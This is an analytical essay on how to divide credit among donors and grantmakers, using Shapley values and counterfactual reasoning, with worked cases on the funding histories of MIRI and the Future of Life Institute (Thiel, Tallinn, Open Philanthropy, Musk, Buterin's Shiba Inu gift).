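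Since 2025, Coefficient Giving has offered multi-donor funds, in which several donors pool their money and Coefficient Giving's staff choose the grants. An outside donor's credit depends partly on how Good Ventures responds. Suppose the staff find $50 million worth of good AI safety grants, and an outside donor contributes $5 million. If Good Ventures would otherwise have paid for all of them and now gives $5 million less, AI safety groups receive nothing extra, and the outside donor gets credit only for what Good Ventures does with the money it saved. If Good Ventures had instead fixed its contribution at $45 million, the outside donor has paid for $5 million in additional grants.

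The staff's credit depends on what the outside donor would have done alone. If she would have supported the same organizations, the staff have mainly saved her time. If she would have chosen differently, the staff have gained influence over her $5 million, and the field has lost an independent funder who might have backed a group they rejected.

To divide credit for one organization, we can treat a pooled fund as a single player, as we did with small donors. Suppose the fund's Shapley value is 40 and the staff deserve a fifth of it, as in the example with one donor and one adviser. The staff get 8 and the donors share 32 in proportion to their gifts, so a donor who gave a tenth of the money gets 3.2.

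## Worked case: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI has had 4,813 donors since it started as the Singularity Institute in 2000, but a few of them gave most of the money. Thiel was the main backer in the early years, Open Philanthropy gave its large grants between 2016 and 2020, and cryptocurrency investors made very large gifts in 2021.

### The funding record

Most of the early dates below come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The amounts for 2007 come from *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's analysis of the institute's tax filings. The institute announced the amounts of the 2017 and 2021 cryptocurrency gifts.

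| When | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | Founders and small donors | Small; about $32,000 in hand at the end of 2004 |
| 2006 | Thiel | $100,000, matching other gifts |
| 2007 | Thiel, Robert Zahra, Brian Cartmell | $125,000, $123,000 and $75,000 |
| 2010 | Thiel | $250,000 |
| Winter 2010–11 | Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Up to $125,000, matching other gifts |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
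| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2017 | Buterin and an anonymous Ethereum investor | $763,970 and $1.01 million |
| 2018 | A second anonymous Ethereum investor | Not given in the institute's donor list |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2.65 million over two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7.70 million over two years |
| 2021 | Buterin and the anonymous investor of 2018 | $4.38 million and $15.59 million |

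According to the filings for 2002 to 2005, no public donations paid for Yudkowsky's research grants. The money for the grants presumably came from someone close to the institute, most likely one of its founders.

People often put Thiel's total at $1.6 million. MIRI's *Top Contributors* confirms this, listing $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation, but the dated gifts in the table account for only $475,000 of it. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a secondhand account, credits him with half of a $400,000 matching fund in 2007, although the filings show only $125,000 from him that year. The filings are the better record, because a matching fund is a pledge and other donors may not have given enough to draw all of it.

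Tallinn's total in his own name is $1,631,447, almost the same as Thiel's. But the institute also received $3,372,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1,101,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, both of which have distributed his money. Longterm Wiki, an online database, lists him as the source of the fund's grant to the institute in the first funding round of 2020. If all of that money was his, he gave about $6.1 million, nearly four times as much as Thiel. The true figure may be lower, because the fund has had other donors. The totals for recent donors also include any matching money their gifts attracted, so the same dollar can be counted for two donors.

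MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names most of the donors who have given at least $500,000, but not the amounts. The donors whose totals we know appear in descending order of size, so we can probably infer roughly how much the others gave. The anonymous investor of 2018 and 2021 comes first, ahead of Open Philanthropy with $15.9 million. This person gave $15.6 million in 2021 alone and is probably the largest donor in the institute's history. Thiel's $1.6 million is only about 3% of what the large donors have given, but in 2010 he provided between a third and a half of the institute's income. Dividing credit in proportion to donations over the whole 26 years would hide that, so we need to divide it period by period.

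### The money that didn't come from Ben Delo

When MIRI (2020) announced its largest grant from Open Philanthropy, it attributed about $6.24 million to Open Philanthropy's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and $1.46 million to a new partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy abandoned the partnership after Delo faced legal charges, and has since stated that it never received any money from him and that Moskovitz and Tuna paid for every grant he was supposed to co-fund.

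The mistake is still easy to make. The institute corrected its announcement but referred only to "other funders", which could suggest that a third party contributed. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists the grant as $6,243,750, exactly $1.46 million less than the figure on Open Philanthropy's page. The institute counts the full amount. Open Philanthropy's four general grants and a separate $150,000 for a retraining program add up to $14,756,250, within $2,000 of the total in an older copy of MIRI's *Top Contributors*.

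A bundled grant like this one can distort the division of credit in two ways. A proportional division based on the announcement would give Delo 19% of the credit for the grant. He would also look like an independent donor willing to support the institute, which would make us overestimate the chance that another donor could have replaced Open Philanthropy.

When Delo's promised $1.46 million fell through, Moskovitz and Tuna replaced all of it. Open Philanthropy had already told grantees about the money and may have felt obliged to honor the full amount, so this doesn't show that Delo's replacement probability was 1. If Delo had never been involved, Open Philanthropy might have offered only $6.24 million from the start.

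### Could the institute have survived without Thiel?

In an interview with Karnofsky (2011), the institute's staff estimated that it spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including Thiel's $250,000. Its four full-time employees earned about $226,000 in total. Without Thiel's money, the institute would have had between $250,000 and $450,000. It could have kept all four employees, but at the lower figure it would have lost most of its fellowship program, which cost about $15,000 a month.

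The institute had recently survived a similar loss. In 2009 a former contractor stole $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007, but *SIAI* judged 2009 more productive than the year before. Permanently losing a donor would have been worse than a single theft. *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the same analysis, predicted that losing any major donor would force the institute to cut its services, which is much less severe than closing.

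Tallinn's early gifts mattered less for the institute's survival, because when he began giving it had a small surplus and no immediate plans for more money. The founders and small donors were the hardest to do without, because they kept the institute going for about five years before Thiel's first recorded gift.

We can turn this into a table of group values for 2010, with the year's work worth 100. "Everyone else" means the founders and all other donors, including those who paid for the early years. We assume they could have sustained a smaller institute worth 50, and that Tallinn's own gift added 5. We use r for the chance that Tallinn would have covered Thiel's gift if Thiel had given nothing.

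| Funders available | Value of the year's work |
|---|---|
| Thiel, Tallinn or both, without everyone else | 0 |
| Everyone else | 50 |
| Everyone else and Thiel | 95 |
| Everyone else and Tallinn | 55 + 45r |
| All of them | 100 |

Tallinn had only just become a donor, so r may have been as low as 0.1. But he was rich and openly supported the institute, so it could also have been 0.6. We calculate the proportional shares from the middle of the income range and assume that Tallinn paid half of the matching fund he shared with Evans.

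| Rule | Thiel | Tallinn | Everyone else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional share | 42 | 10 | 48 | 100 |
| Counterfactual credit, r = 0.1 | 40.5 | 5 | 100 | 145.5 |
| Counterfactual credit, r = 0.6 | 18 | 5 | 100 | 123 |
| Shapley value, r = 0.1 | 21 | 3 | 76 | 100 |
| Shapley value, r = 0.6 | 13.5 | 7 | 79.5 | 100 |

The zero in the first row of group values matters more than r. It implies that the early donors were indispensable, which is reasonable for the whole period from 2000. But if we take the institute's existence in 2010 for granted and ask only who paid that year, Thiel's money alone could also have sustained a small institute, as could Tallinn's if he had replaced Thiel. If that small institute was also worth 50, Thiel's Shapley value rises to 46 at the low r and 34 at the high r, while everyone else gets about 48 in both cases.

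In all these versions, Thiel gets less than half the credit and everyone else combined gets more than he does, though at one end of the range by only two points. We can't say whether his share was closer to 14% or 46%.

Only a low r is plausible for 2006 to 2009, because Tallinn hadn't started giving. But Thiel still wasn't the only large donor, since Zahra and Cartmell together gave more than he did in 2007.

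### GiveWell's refusals

The organization that became Open Philanthropy seems unlikely to have taken Thiel's place, because Karnofsky considered the institute several times in those years and was never persuaded. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that he didn't think it was a strong opportunity for donors, and in the 2011 interview he wondered whether its existing donors should stop giving.

In May 2012 he published a long review explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He argued that an AI built to the institute's theory of "friendliness" would probably still be disastrous, and that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI that would only provide information and leave people to act on it. He also doubted that the staff had achieved enough to justify their confidence in their own reasoning. He thought withholding money would probably help the institute's mission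 more than donating, and suggested that donors who cared about the cause save their money in a fund for later use.

These objections were about the institute's ideas and competence, so they would have applied just as much if Thiel had stopped giving. Tuna read a draft of the review, as did Nick Beckstead, who later investigated Open Philanthropy's 2016 and 2017 grants. Both therefore knew about the institute in 2012, though they may not have agreed with the review. I put the chance that GiveWell or Good Ventures would have replaced Thiel that year at no more than 5%.

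Even in 2016, Open Philanthropy was reluctant to fund the institute. It asked technical advisers and outside academics to review five of the institute's recent results, and compared the combined output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but settled on a single grant of $500,000.

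Open Philanthropy made its 2016 grant partly to recognize past work. It credited the institute with explaining the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI goals that match human values, as early as 2001. Neither that grant nor Thiel's gifts, which began in 2006, can have helped produce that work, so the credit belongs to the founders and the first small donors. Dividing credit by each donor's share of all the money the institute ever received would give most of it to people who arrived much later.

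### How early donors helped to create later ones

The early donors may also deserve some credit for the money that followed. In the familiar account, Tallinn became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays. Kahn instead traces his concern to his investment in the AI company DeepMind, which Thiel also backed. The 2011 interview fits the first account better. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to their ideas, found nobody, and become a donor. They were trying to impress Karnofsky, so their version may be a little neater than what happened. Both the essays and the investment could have influenced Tallinn.

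If Yudkowsky's writing did bring Tallinn in, r should be lower. The same is true for any later funder whom earlier gifts helped to persuade. Suppose Tallinn would have had a 60% chance of covering Thiel's gift if he already cared about AI safety. Without Thiel's money, the smaller institute could probably still have paid Yudkowsky to write, so Tallinn might have had an 80% chance of coming to care, which makes r 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If that chance was only 30%, r is 0.18. Both figures are within the range we used. Without the founders and small donors, there might have been no institute to pay Yudkowsky, so they have a stronger claim than Thiel to credit for Tallinn becoming a donor.

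According to Timelines Wiki, at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had early contact with it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The link to Open Philanthropy is better documented, because Open Philanthropy itself writes that years of informal conversations with the institute contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk and eventually make it a focus area.

That influence could be worth more than the institute's own research. One percent of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 is about $4 million, more than twice what Thiel gave in total. How much of this counts as credit depends on how much sooner Open Philanthropy entered the field because of the institute, and on what the money would otherwise have funded. Any harm should count too. Open Philanthropy also thought the institute's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more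 dismissive of the problem.

### Open Philanthropy and the other half of the budget

Open Philanthropy came to view the institute more favorably after a machine learning researcher it respected gave a very positive review of the institute's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced that Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of the institute's budget, in line with its general preference not to provide more than that.

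MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* describes a grant of $1.25 million a year, half of what the institute had conservatively estimated it could use well each year. The grant depended on the institute raising the other half elsewhere.

Taken literally, the condition gives the other donors leverage as a group, because without them Open Philanthropy would have paid nothing. But a typical donor had no such leverage. The institute had raised $1.6 million in 2015 without Open Philanthropy, $350,000 more than the condition required. At that level, a donor who withheld $10,000 would not have put the grant at risk, and the cryptocurrency gifts of 2017 widened the margin. Extra gifts could still have attracted more money later, because Open Philanthropy was open to giving more if the institute could use it well and raise enough to keep the grant within half of its funding.

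The condition may also have been less strict than it sounded. In 2020, Open Philanthropy's grants totaled $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of the institute's predicted budget. A committee set the amounts of the 2019 grant (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019) and the 2020 grant by combining its members' judgments. If Open Philanthropy was willing to fund more than half the budget in 2020, it might also have given something in 2017 had the other donors fallen short.

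The table below divides the credit for each year's work under the 2017 grant. We assume that a year's budget of $2.5 million produced 100 units, and that both halves of the money were equally useful. This time, r is the chance that other donors would have given an extra $1.25 million if Open Philanthropy had not paid its half. The low value is 0.2, because Open Philanthropy expected the institute to attract less money from traditional funders than other AI research did. The high value is 0.7, because cryptocurrency had just made several sympathetic people rich. Their 2017 gifts aren't evidence that they would have replaced Open Philanthropy's half, since they gave that money while Open Philanthropy was paying.

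| Rule | Open Philanthropy, strict condition | Other donors, strict condition | Open Philanthropy, no real condition | Other donors, no real condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional share | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Counterfactual credit, r = 0.2 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Counterfactual credit, r = 0.7 | 15 | 100 | 15 | 50 |
| Shapley value, r = 0.2 | 20 | 80 | 45 | 55 |
| Shapley value, r = 0.7 | 7.5 | 92.5 | 32.5 | 67.5 |

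Open Philanthropy gets at most half the credit, and the other donors get the rest. The Shapley values depend more on whether Open Philanthropy's grant was really conditional on other donors giving than on r. Open Philanthropy deserves a larger share of the credit for its $1.25 million if it would have given the money anyway than if it was only willing to follow others.

The 2020 grant may also have affected other funders. The institute had expected $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative that year but received $300,000, which it announced together with Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million. Funging would explain the smaller gift, but there is no direct evidence that the initiative cut its grant for that reason.

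### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

The two 2021 gifts totaled almost $20 million, enough to fund several years of work. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows that in 2024 the institute raised $1.53 million, spent $6.51 million and still had $16.5 million in assets. About three-quarters of that year's spending came from money it already had, so dividing credit for the 2024 work among that year's donors would credit the wrong people for most of it.

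Open Philanthropy's total has grown by only about $1.2 million since the older copy of the donor list. Open Philanthropy may have given less because the institute no longer needed the money, in which case the cryptocurrency gifts partly replaced its grants. It may instead have lost interest, or the institute may not have asked.

We can use the replacement formula to see how much this matters. Suppose there was a probability r that Open Philanthropy would have continued to pay 60% of the budget, in which case 40% of the value would have been lost. If its money did equally good work elsewhere, the cryptocurrency donors get all 100 units of credit whatever r is. If the institute was three times as valuable as Open Philanthropy's other options, they get 100 − 40r, which falls from 92 to 72 as r rises from 0.2 to 0.7. So the cryptocurrency donors keep most of the credit unless the institute was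 far better than the alternatives and Open Philanthropy was almost certain to renew its support.

The value of the work is much less certain. In 2018 the institute decided to keep most of its research private by default. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years, arguing that secrecy was a poor way to raise money from the public. We can still estimate each funder's share of the later work, but outsiders know little about what that work produced.

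### Thiel's change of mind

*Thiel on AI and Racing with China* (2024) describes Thiel as an early funder who had been away from the institute's circles for about a decade. By January 2023, he had publicly turned against the institute. He recalled supporting an organization that wanted to speed up technology, and complained that by 2015 it had lost its drive and come to see AI as dangerous. He thought something Yudkowsky published in April 2022 confirmed his suspicion that the institute had become Luddite.

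His change of mind doesn't reduce his counterfactual credit for the earlier gifts. The $250,000 he gave in 2010 paid for the same salaries and programs whatever he thought in 2023, and his Shapley value and proportional share for that year don't change either. But because he changed his mind, we shouldn't count him as a possible replacement for later donors. If his criticism has discouraged other people from giving, that is a separate effect of his later actions.

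Thiel's motive for giving affects how we judge his foresight. Karnofsky suspected in 2012 that Thiel supported the institute because of its conferences, or because he liked ambitious technology in general, and Thiel's own account is consistent with that. If Thiel meant to fund faster progress and his money instead helped produce an early warning about AI, he deserves less praise for his judgment than someone who gave the same amount because of the danger.

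Thiel might reply that the warning did harm by making people want to slow AI down. If he is right, the value we have been dividing is negative, and he and the institute's other funders share the blame.

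## Worked case: the Future of Life Institute

Most of the Future of Life Institute's money has come from two people, Elon Musk in 2015 and Vitalik Buterin in 2021. The institute granted much of it to others, so we have to divide credit not only among the donors but also between them and the people who chose the grants.

### The 2015 research grants

In January 2015 the institute held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. Soon afterwards, Musk announced that he would give the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute invited proposals for a first round of about $6 million, and 37 of nearly 300 applicants won grants.

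Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, added $1,186,000. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), program officer Howie Lempel reviewed the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute that it planned to recommend at least $1 million. It settled on the final amount when the review panel met in late June, because that was enough to fund every proposal in the panel's strongest group.

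The institute had to spend $2 million of Musk's gift in each of three years. This condition made short projects hard to fit in, which gave Open Philanthropy's money some leverage. For example, if the panel chose three-year projects costing $1.7 million a year and one-year projects costing $300,000, the institute would spend the full $2 million in the first year but leave $600,000 unspent over the next two, because any additional three-year project would exceed the first year's limit. If Open Philanthropy paid for the one-year projects, the institute could fund another $300,000 a year of three-year projects. Open Philanthropy's $300,000 would raise total spending from $5.4 million to $6.3 million.

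The real leverage was probably smaller. Lempel also asked some applicants to spread their one- or two-year budgets over a longer period, and many agreed. That solved part of the problem without any money from Open Philanthropy.

### Open Philanthropy's review of its own grant

Funders rarely publish an estimate of what a grant changed, but Open Philanthropy did so after the projects had been running for a year and a half. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) covers whether Open Philanthropy's involvement had improved the selection of projects, which projects it was responsible for, and how those projects were going.

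The review is informal and relies mainly on the impressions of Lempel and Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy. They also consulted the projects' first-year reports. Both men were assessing their own work, and the institute's staff read the review before publication. It is still fairly candid. Lempel thought the benefits justified the money but was less sure that they justified the substantial time he had spent.

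About eight of the 37 funded projects were below the cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to recommend its grant. Six of these seemed to have gone fairly well after a year, and two had made less progress than expected.

By 2017, Open Philanthropy had become less certain that those eight projects depended on its money. In 2015 it had thought it very unlikely that the competition would have funded the extra proposals without the grant, but it now found it plausible that the panel would have funded some of them anyway by cutting other projects' budgets. If so, the grant partly paid for larger budgets for other projects, and the list of eight doesn't fully describe its effect. The grant still gave the competition $1,186,000 more to spend, unless Musk would have given that amount as well.

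Open Philanthropy also claimed most of the credit for four projects that it thought would not have reached the second round without Amodei, who sat on the review panel. He had argued for eleven proposals, ten of which advanced and four of which won grants. Open Philanthropy doesn't say whether these four were among the eight below the cutoff, so the two claims together cover between eight and twelve projects.

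The claim about Amodei's four projects probably overstates his credit. If Musk's fixed budget paid for them, they displaced other proposals, and Amodei deserves credit only for how much better they were than those proposals. His support could still have been valuable, since the panel later approved four of his choices on their merits.

Open Philanthropy claimed less credit for the competition's effect on the field. The institute reported that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and grantees had organized or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought the competition had also made AI safety more respectable among researchers. But the competition would have gone ahead without the top-up, so Open Philanthropy judged that its own marginal effect on these benefits was relatively small.

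Some of the research might have happened without the competition. Eight grants went to people or organizations in the effective altruism community that were somewhat likely to pursue similar projects anyway, and Open Philanthropy thought this was also true of at least some of six policy and strategy projects. It had also become more worried that researchers would describe their existing work as safety research to win a grant. Both problems reduce the value to be divided among the funders.

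### Could Musk's other $4 million have paid for the same projects?

Musk had pledged $10 million, and the first round was to use only $6 million of it. If the institute could have drawn on the remaining $4 million, Open Philanthropy's top-up partly substituted for Musk's money.

The evidence from 2015 suggests this was unlikely. The institute had set the $6 million limit at the outset and called the competition the first wave of a larger program. It advised applicants to ask for small budgets and seek follow-up grants, which it hoped to offer "in the near future". Open Philanthropy considered whether the limit might rise because the proposals were so good, and gave its money only after deciding that it probably wouldn't.

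Neither of Open Philanthropy's accounts mentions anyone asking Musk to release the money early. That is weak evidence that he would have refused, because the institute had little reason to ask once Open Philanthropy had promised at least $1 million. A reasonable range for the probability that Musk's reserve would have covered the extra projects is 0.1 to 0.5.

Even if it had, the $1,186,000 would no longer have been available for later grants. We can use the replacement formula, with r as the chance that Musk's reserve would have paid, and g as the value of a dollar saved for later compared with a dollar spent in 2015. If the top-up paid for eight projects, then:

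Open Philanthropy's credit = 8 × [(1 − r) + r × g]

If r is 0.5 and the saved money was half as useful later, the credit is 6 projects. If it was just as useful later, the credit is 8 projects for any r. If Musk never gave the saved money to anything useful, the credit falls to 4 projects.

We can't tell from the institute's income whether it received Musk's full pledge. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists contributions of $13.3 million from all donors between 2015 and 2020. Open Philanthropy provided nearly $1.3 million of that through its top-up and a later $100,000 grant. If Musk provided $10 million, the remaining donors gave only about $2 million in six years, which is possible for an organization run by volunteers. But he may have given less than he pledged, or paid some grantees without going through the institute.

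### Dividing credit for the 37 projects

For simplicity, we treat all 37 projects as equally valuable and assume that the institute spent $6 million of Musk's money on them. We also assume that the competition would not have happened without Musk. With Musk as the only funder, it would have funded 29 projects, plus an expected 8r more from his reserve. To show how much funging could matter, we give the saved money no other value.

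| Rule | Musk | Open Philanthropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional share | 30.9 | 6.1 | 37 |
| Counterfactual credit, r = 0.1 | 37 | 7.2 | 44.2 |
| Counterfactual credit, r = 0.5 | 37 | 4 | 41 |
| Shapley value, r = 0.1 | 33.4 | 3.6 | 37 |
| Shapley value, r = 0.5 | 35 | 2 | 37 |

Open Philanthropy's gift was useful only if Musk had already paid for a competition, so Open Philanthropy adds nothing if it joins first. Its Shapley value is therefore half its counterfactual credit.

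That may be slightly unfair to Open Philanthropy, which named AI risk as a priority in March 2015 and might have paid for a smaller competition itself. If there was a 25% chance that it would have funded ten projects without Musk, his counterfactual credit falls from 37 to 34.5. At r = 0.1, Open Philanthropy's Shapley value rises from 3.6 to about 4.9. But the Puerto Rico conference and Musk's pledge may have helped make AI risk a priority for Open Philanthropy, in which case the 25% is too high.

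The eight extra projects were probably somewhat weaker than the other 29, since they were below the cutoff. If each was worth half as much as one of the others, all of Open Philanthropy's counterfactual credits and Shapley values in the table would halve. Its proportional share of the total would still be 16.5%. Other funders might also have supported some of the eight, which would lower its credit further.

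### Credit for persuading Musk and choosing the grants

The institute's conference probably helped persuade Musk to give, and the institute then regranted his money through the competition. When Open Philanthropy made its $100,000 grant for general support, it wrote that the conference had allowed the institute to "mobilize private funding". Musk announced his gift soon after the conference, which supports this, but he may already have been planning to give. He also backed OpenAI at the end of 2015, so he was willing to spend money on AI through other organizations, though the conference could have influenced that decision too.

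To separate the two roles, suppose the research that Musk paid for was worth 100, and there was only a 10% chance that he would have funded equally good research without persuasion. Suppose also that if someone had persuaded him but the institute had not run the competition, another regrantor would have funded research worth 70.

| Who takes part | Value of the research |
|---|---|
| Musk alone | 10 |
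| Musk and the institute as regrantor | 10 |
| Musk and those who persuaded him | 70 |
| All three | 100 |
| Any group without Musk | 0 |

The Shapley values are 50 for Musk, 40 for those who persuaded him and 10 for the regrantor. If Musk had already been likely to give, the persuaders would get much less. For example, if the value were 50 instead of 10 for Musk alone and for Musk with the regrantor, and 85 instead of 70 for Musk with the persuaders, Musk would get 72.5, the persuaders 22.5 and the regrantor 5.

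If the institute did all the persuading, we should treat it as one player, since the same people organized the conference and ran the competition. In the first version, its share is then 45 and Musk's is 55. These are shares of the credit for the research that Musk funded. The institute also earned part of the credit for the research that Open Philanthropy funded.

The institute's share of the credit as regrantor depends on how well it chose projects compared with whoever might have replaced it. Open Philanthropy thought the panel was strong and its decisions sound. But the process was rushed, and the institute pressed applicants to lower their budgets, telling them that $250,000 projects had a much better chance than $500,000 ones. Some strong applicants withdrew between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason. It thought these withdrawals might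 partly explain why the winning projects included little work on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. A university or an experienced foundation might have avoided some of these mistakes, but it might not have attracted nearly 300 applications for research that few academics had considered.

The institute's expenses in 2014 were only $22,410, and its directors were unpaid in 2015. Musk's money therefore did more to start a research grant program than to keep the institute running. The volunteers, and the donors who gave about $200,000 in 2014, have a stronger claim than Musk to have founded it.

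### What Buterin's gift was worth

In 2020, the institute received less than $500,000 in contributions. The next year it received $670.5 million, almost all from Buterin's gift of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency tokens. Intellispect, which republishes tax filings, shows noncash gifts of $665.9 million for 2021. That figure was nominal, because nobody could be sure of selling so many tokens at the market price.

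Buterin had publicly given away a similar number of tokens that May. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, reported that he had sent an Indian relief fund more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and other tokens, nominally worth about $1.2 billion. The price of Shiba Inu fell by 33% after the gift, and the head of one cryptocurrency exchange warned that the fund would probably raise far less than the nominal value.

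In March 2026, Buterin distanced himself from the institute's turn to political advocacy. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), he said he had expected the institute to raise $10 million to $25 million from the tokens, but it sold roughly $500 million worth.

The filings are consistent with his figure. In 2021 the institute reported a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales. If all of that loss came from the tokens, subtracting it from their nominal value of $665.9 million leaves $542.3 million. The "$1 billion" in the headline is much higher than either number, so it shouldn't be used to calculate credit.

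Whoever sold the tokens may deserve a large share of the credit for the money. If an ordinary charity would have raised $25 million from them and the institute raised $500 million by selling more skillfully, the Shapley values are $262.5 million for Buterin and $237.5 million for the institute. If any charity could have raised $500 million because demand was strong, Buterin gets all the credit. We can't tell from his low estimate which case is closer to the truth, since he could have misjudged either the sellers or the market.

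### How much the institute spent, kept and passed on

At the end of 2021, the institute had $537.1 million. A year later it had $11.6 million. Most of the money had gone to other organizations or disappeared in investment losses, as the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* and the recipients' filings show:

| Use of the money in 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grant to the Lightcone Foundation | $162.6 million |
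| Future of Life Foundation, probably all from the institute | $25.0 million |
| Other grants | $185.1 million |
| Investment losses | $150.8 million |
| The institute's own programs and running costs | $6.3 million |
| Left at the end of the year | $11.6 million |

These add up to slightly more than $537.1 million because the institute also received $4.4 million in interest, dividends and small donations.

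The grant to the Lightcone Foundation (not the platform Lightcone Commons) went to a closely related organization. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* describes the payment as money to establish the foundation. Filings on Siviq, another site that republishes tax data, list Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn on the foundation's board in 2022. All four were also on the institute's board. The foundation gave $10 million to a donor-advised fund, an account from which it could recommend later grants, and ended the year with $147.7 million.

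Cause IQ reports that the Future of Life Foundation received $25.0 million in 2022 but doesn't name the donor. The institute's director also sits on that foundation's board, so the institute is the most likely source.

Some of the money later returned to the institute. Kindora lists a $21.05 million grant from the Lightcone Foundation, which exactly matches the institute's 2024 income minus $86,620 from other donors. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* record another $45.2 million from the foundation in 2025. The contributions the institute received from 2021 to 2025 total about $742 million, but $66 million of that came from these two grants, most or all of which was Buterin's money counted a second time.

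If we divided credit by share of income in the latest accounts, the Lightcone Foundation would get 99% of the credit for funding the institute in 2025. To credit the original donor, we have to trace the foundation's money back to Buterin. The institute says on its *Finances* page that part of his gift serves as an endowment and that he is its largest donor by far.

The institute spent about $80 million from 2023 to 2025, including grants to others. Money still in the Lightcone Foundation or a donor-advised fund hasn't produced any research or advocacy yet, so it shouldn't count toward Buterin's credit for past work. The $150.8 million lost on investments will never fund any work. Whoever decided how to invest the money bears some responsibility for the loss, although 2022 was a bad year for many investors and the loss may have looked unlikely beforehand.

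### Could another donor have given as much?

Other donors could probably have kept the institute going, but only at a much smaller size. Buterin's gift was about fifty times the total the institute had received in the previous six years. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists the institute's main institutional funders by 2022 as Open Philanthropy, with $1.9 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with $500,000. Even Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants to the whole field for 2025 came to less than the institute raised from Buterin's tokens.

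The fraction of the value lost even with a replacement, d, should be high here because other donors could have replaced only a small part of the gift. Suppose there was a 90% chance that other donors would have kept a small institute running, but that it would have achieved only 5% as much. Buterin's credit is then 95.5 out of 100, before counting any good those donors did with their money instead. If the small institute had been certain to survive, his credit would still be 95.

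That calculation would give Buterin too much credit if the extra money did little good. The first $10 million may have funded the institute's best opportunities and the last $100 million much weaker ones. If a small institute would have achieved 40% of the total value, Buterin's credit falls to 64 at the same replacement probability.

Open Philanthropy gave the institute $100,000, although it thought other donors would fairly likely have provided most or all of the money the institute needed for 2016. It expected those donors to have similar priorities, so its grant would leave them more money for other work that Open Philanthropy valued.

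### Intention, expectation and result

Buterin expected to give perhaps $25 million at most and gave about $500 million. His counterfactual credit depends on what the full amount achieved, including effects he didn't foresee, and any harm from the advocacy counts against him. His disapproval in 2026 doesn't change what the gift caused, just as Thiel's change of mind doesn't reduce the value of his earlier gifts to MIRI.

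To judge his foresight, we need the gift's expected value in 2021, which may have been well above the most likely amount. Suppose he saw a 95% chance of raising $15 million and a 5% chance of raising $500 million. The expected value would have been $39.25 million, nearly two-thirds of it from the unlikely outcome. A donor in that position should think carefully about what the recipient would do with $500 million, even though it will probably never have that much.

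Buterin could also have set a limit, for example by letting the institute keep the first $25 million and asking it to pass anything more to other charities. The institute describes the gift as unconditional and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. It says the gift helps guarantee its independence, which may be valuable for an organization that wants to criticize AI companies. But by giving up control, Buterin accepted the risk that the institute would use the money in ways he disliked.

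Like a donor's adviser, the institute's leaders deserve credit for the difference between the results of their choices and those a likely substitute would have made, and that difference can be negative. If a substitute would have produced 60 units of value and advocacy lowered the total to 20, the leaders' credit is −40. Buterin's credit is still 20 if nobody would have replaced his gift, because the rest of the work did more good than the advocacy did harm.

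It is hard to measure how much of the money went to advocacy. In 2024, the institute spent $17.4 million, including about $280,000 on outside lobbying and $1.9 million on advertising, according to its filing on Siviq. These two items made up 12% of the total, but they exclude grants to advocacy groups such as Encode and the salaries of policy staff. Some of the advertising may also not have been political. In 2025, the institute spent $46.2 million, including $5.8 million on marketing and communications and $26.7 million on grants. Buterin's objection could therefore apply to a small or large part of the spending, depending on what he counts as political advocacy.

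### The people who supplied the tokens

Buterin received the Shiba Inu tokens as a gift from their creator, who uses the name Ryoshi and said he had given Buterin half of all the coins in 2020. McGregor and colleagues reported that Ryoshi wrote the currency would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin didn't sell his tokens. The gift therefore seems to have been a way to promote the coin, and Ryoshi had no apparent plan to help any charity.

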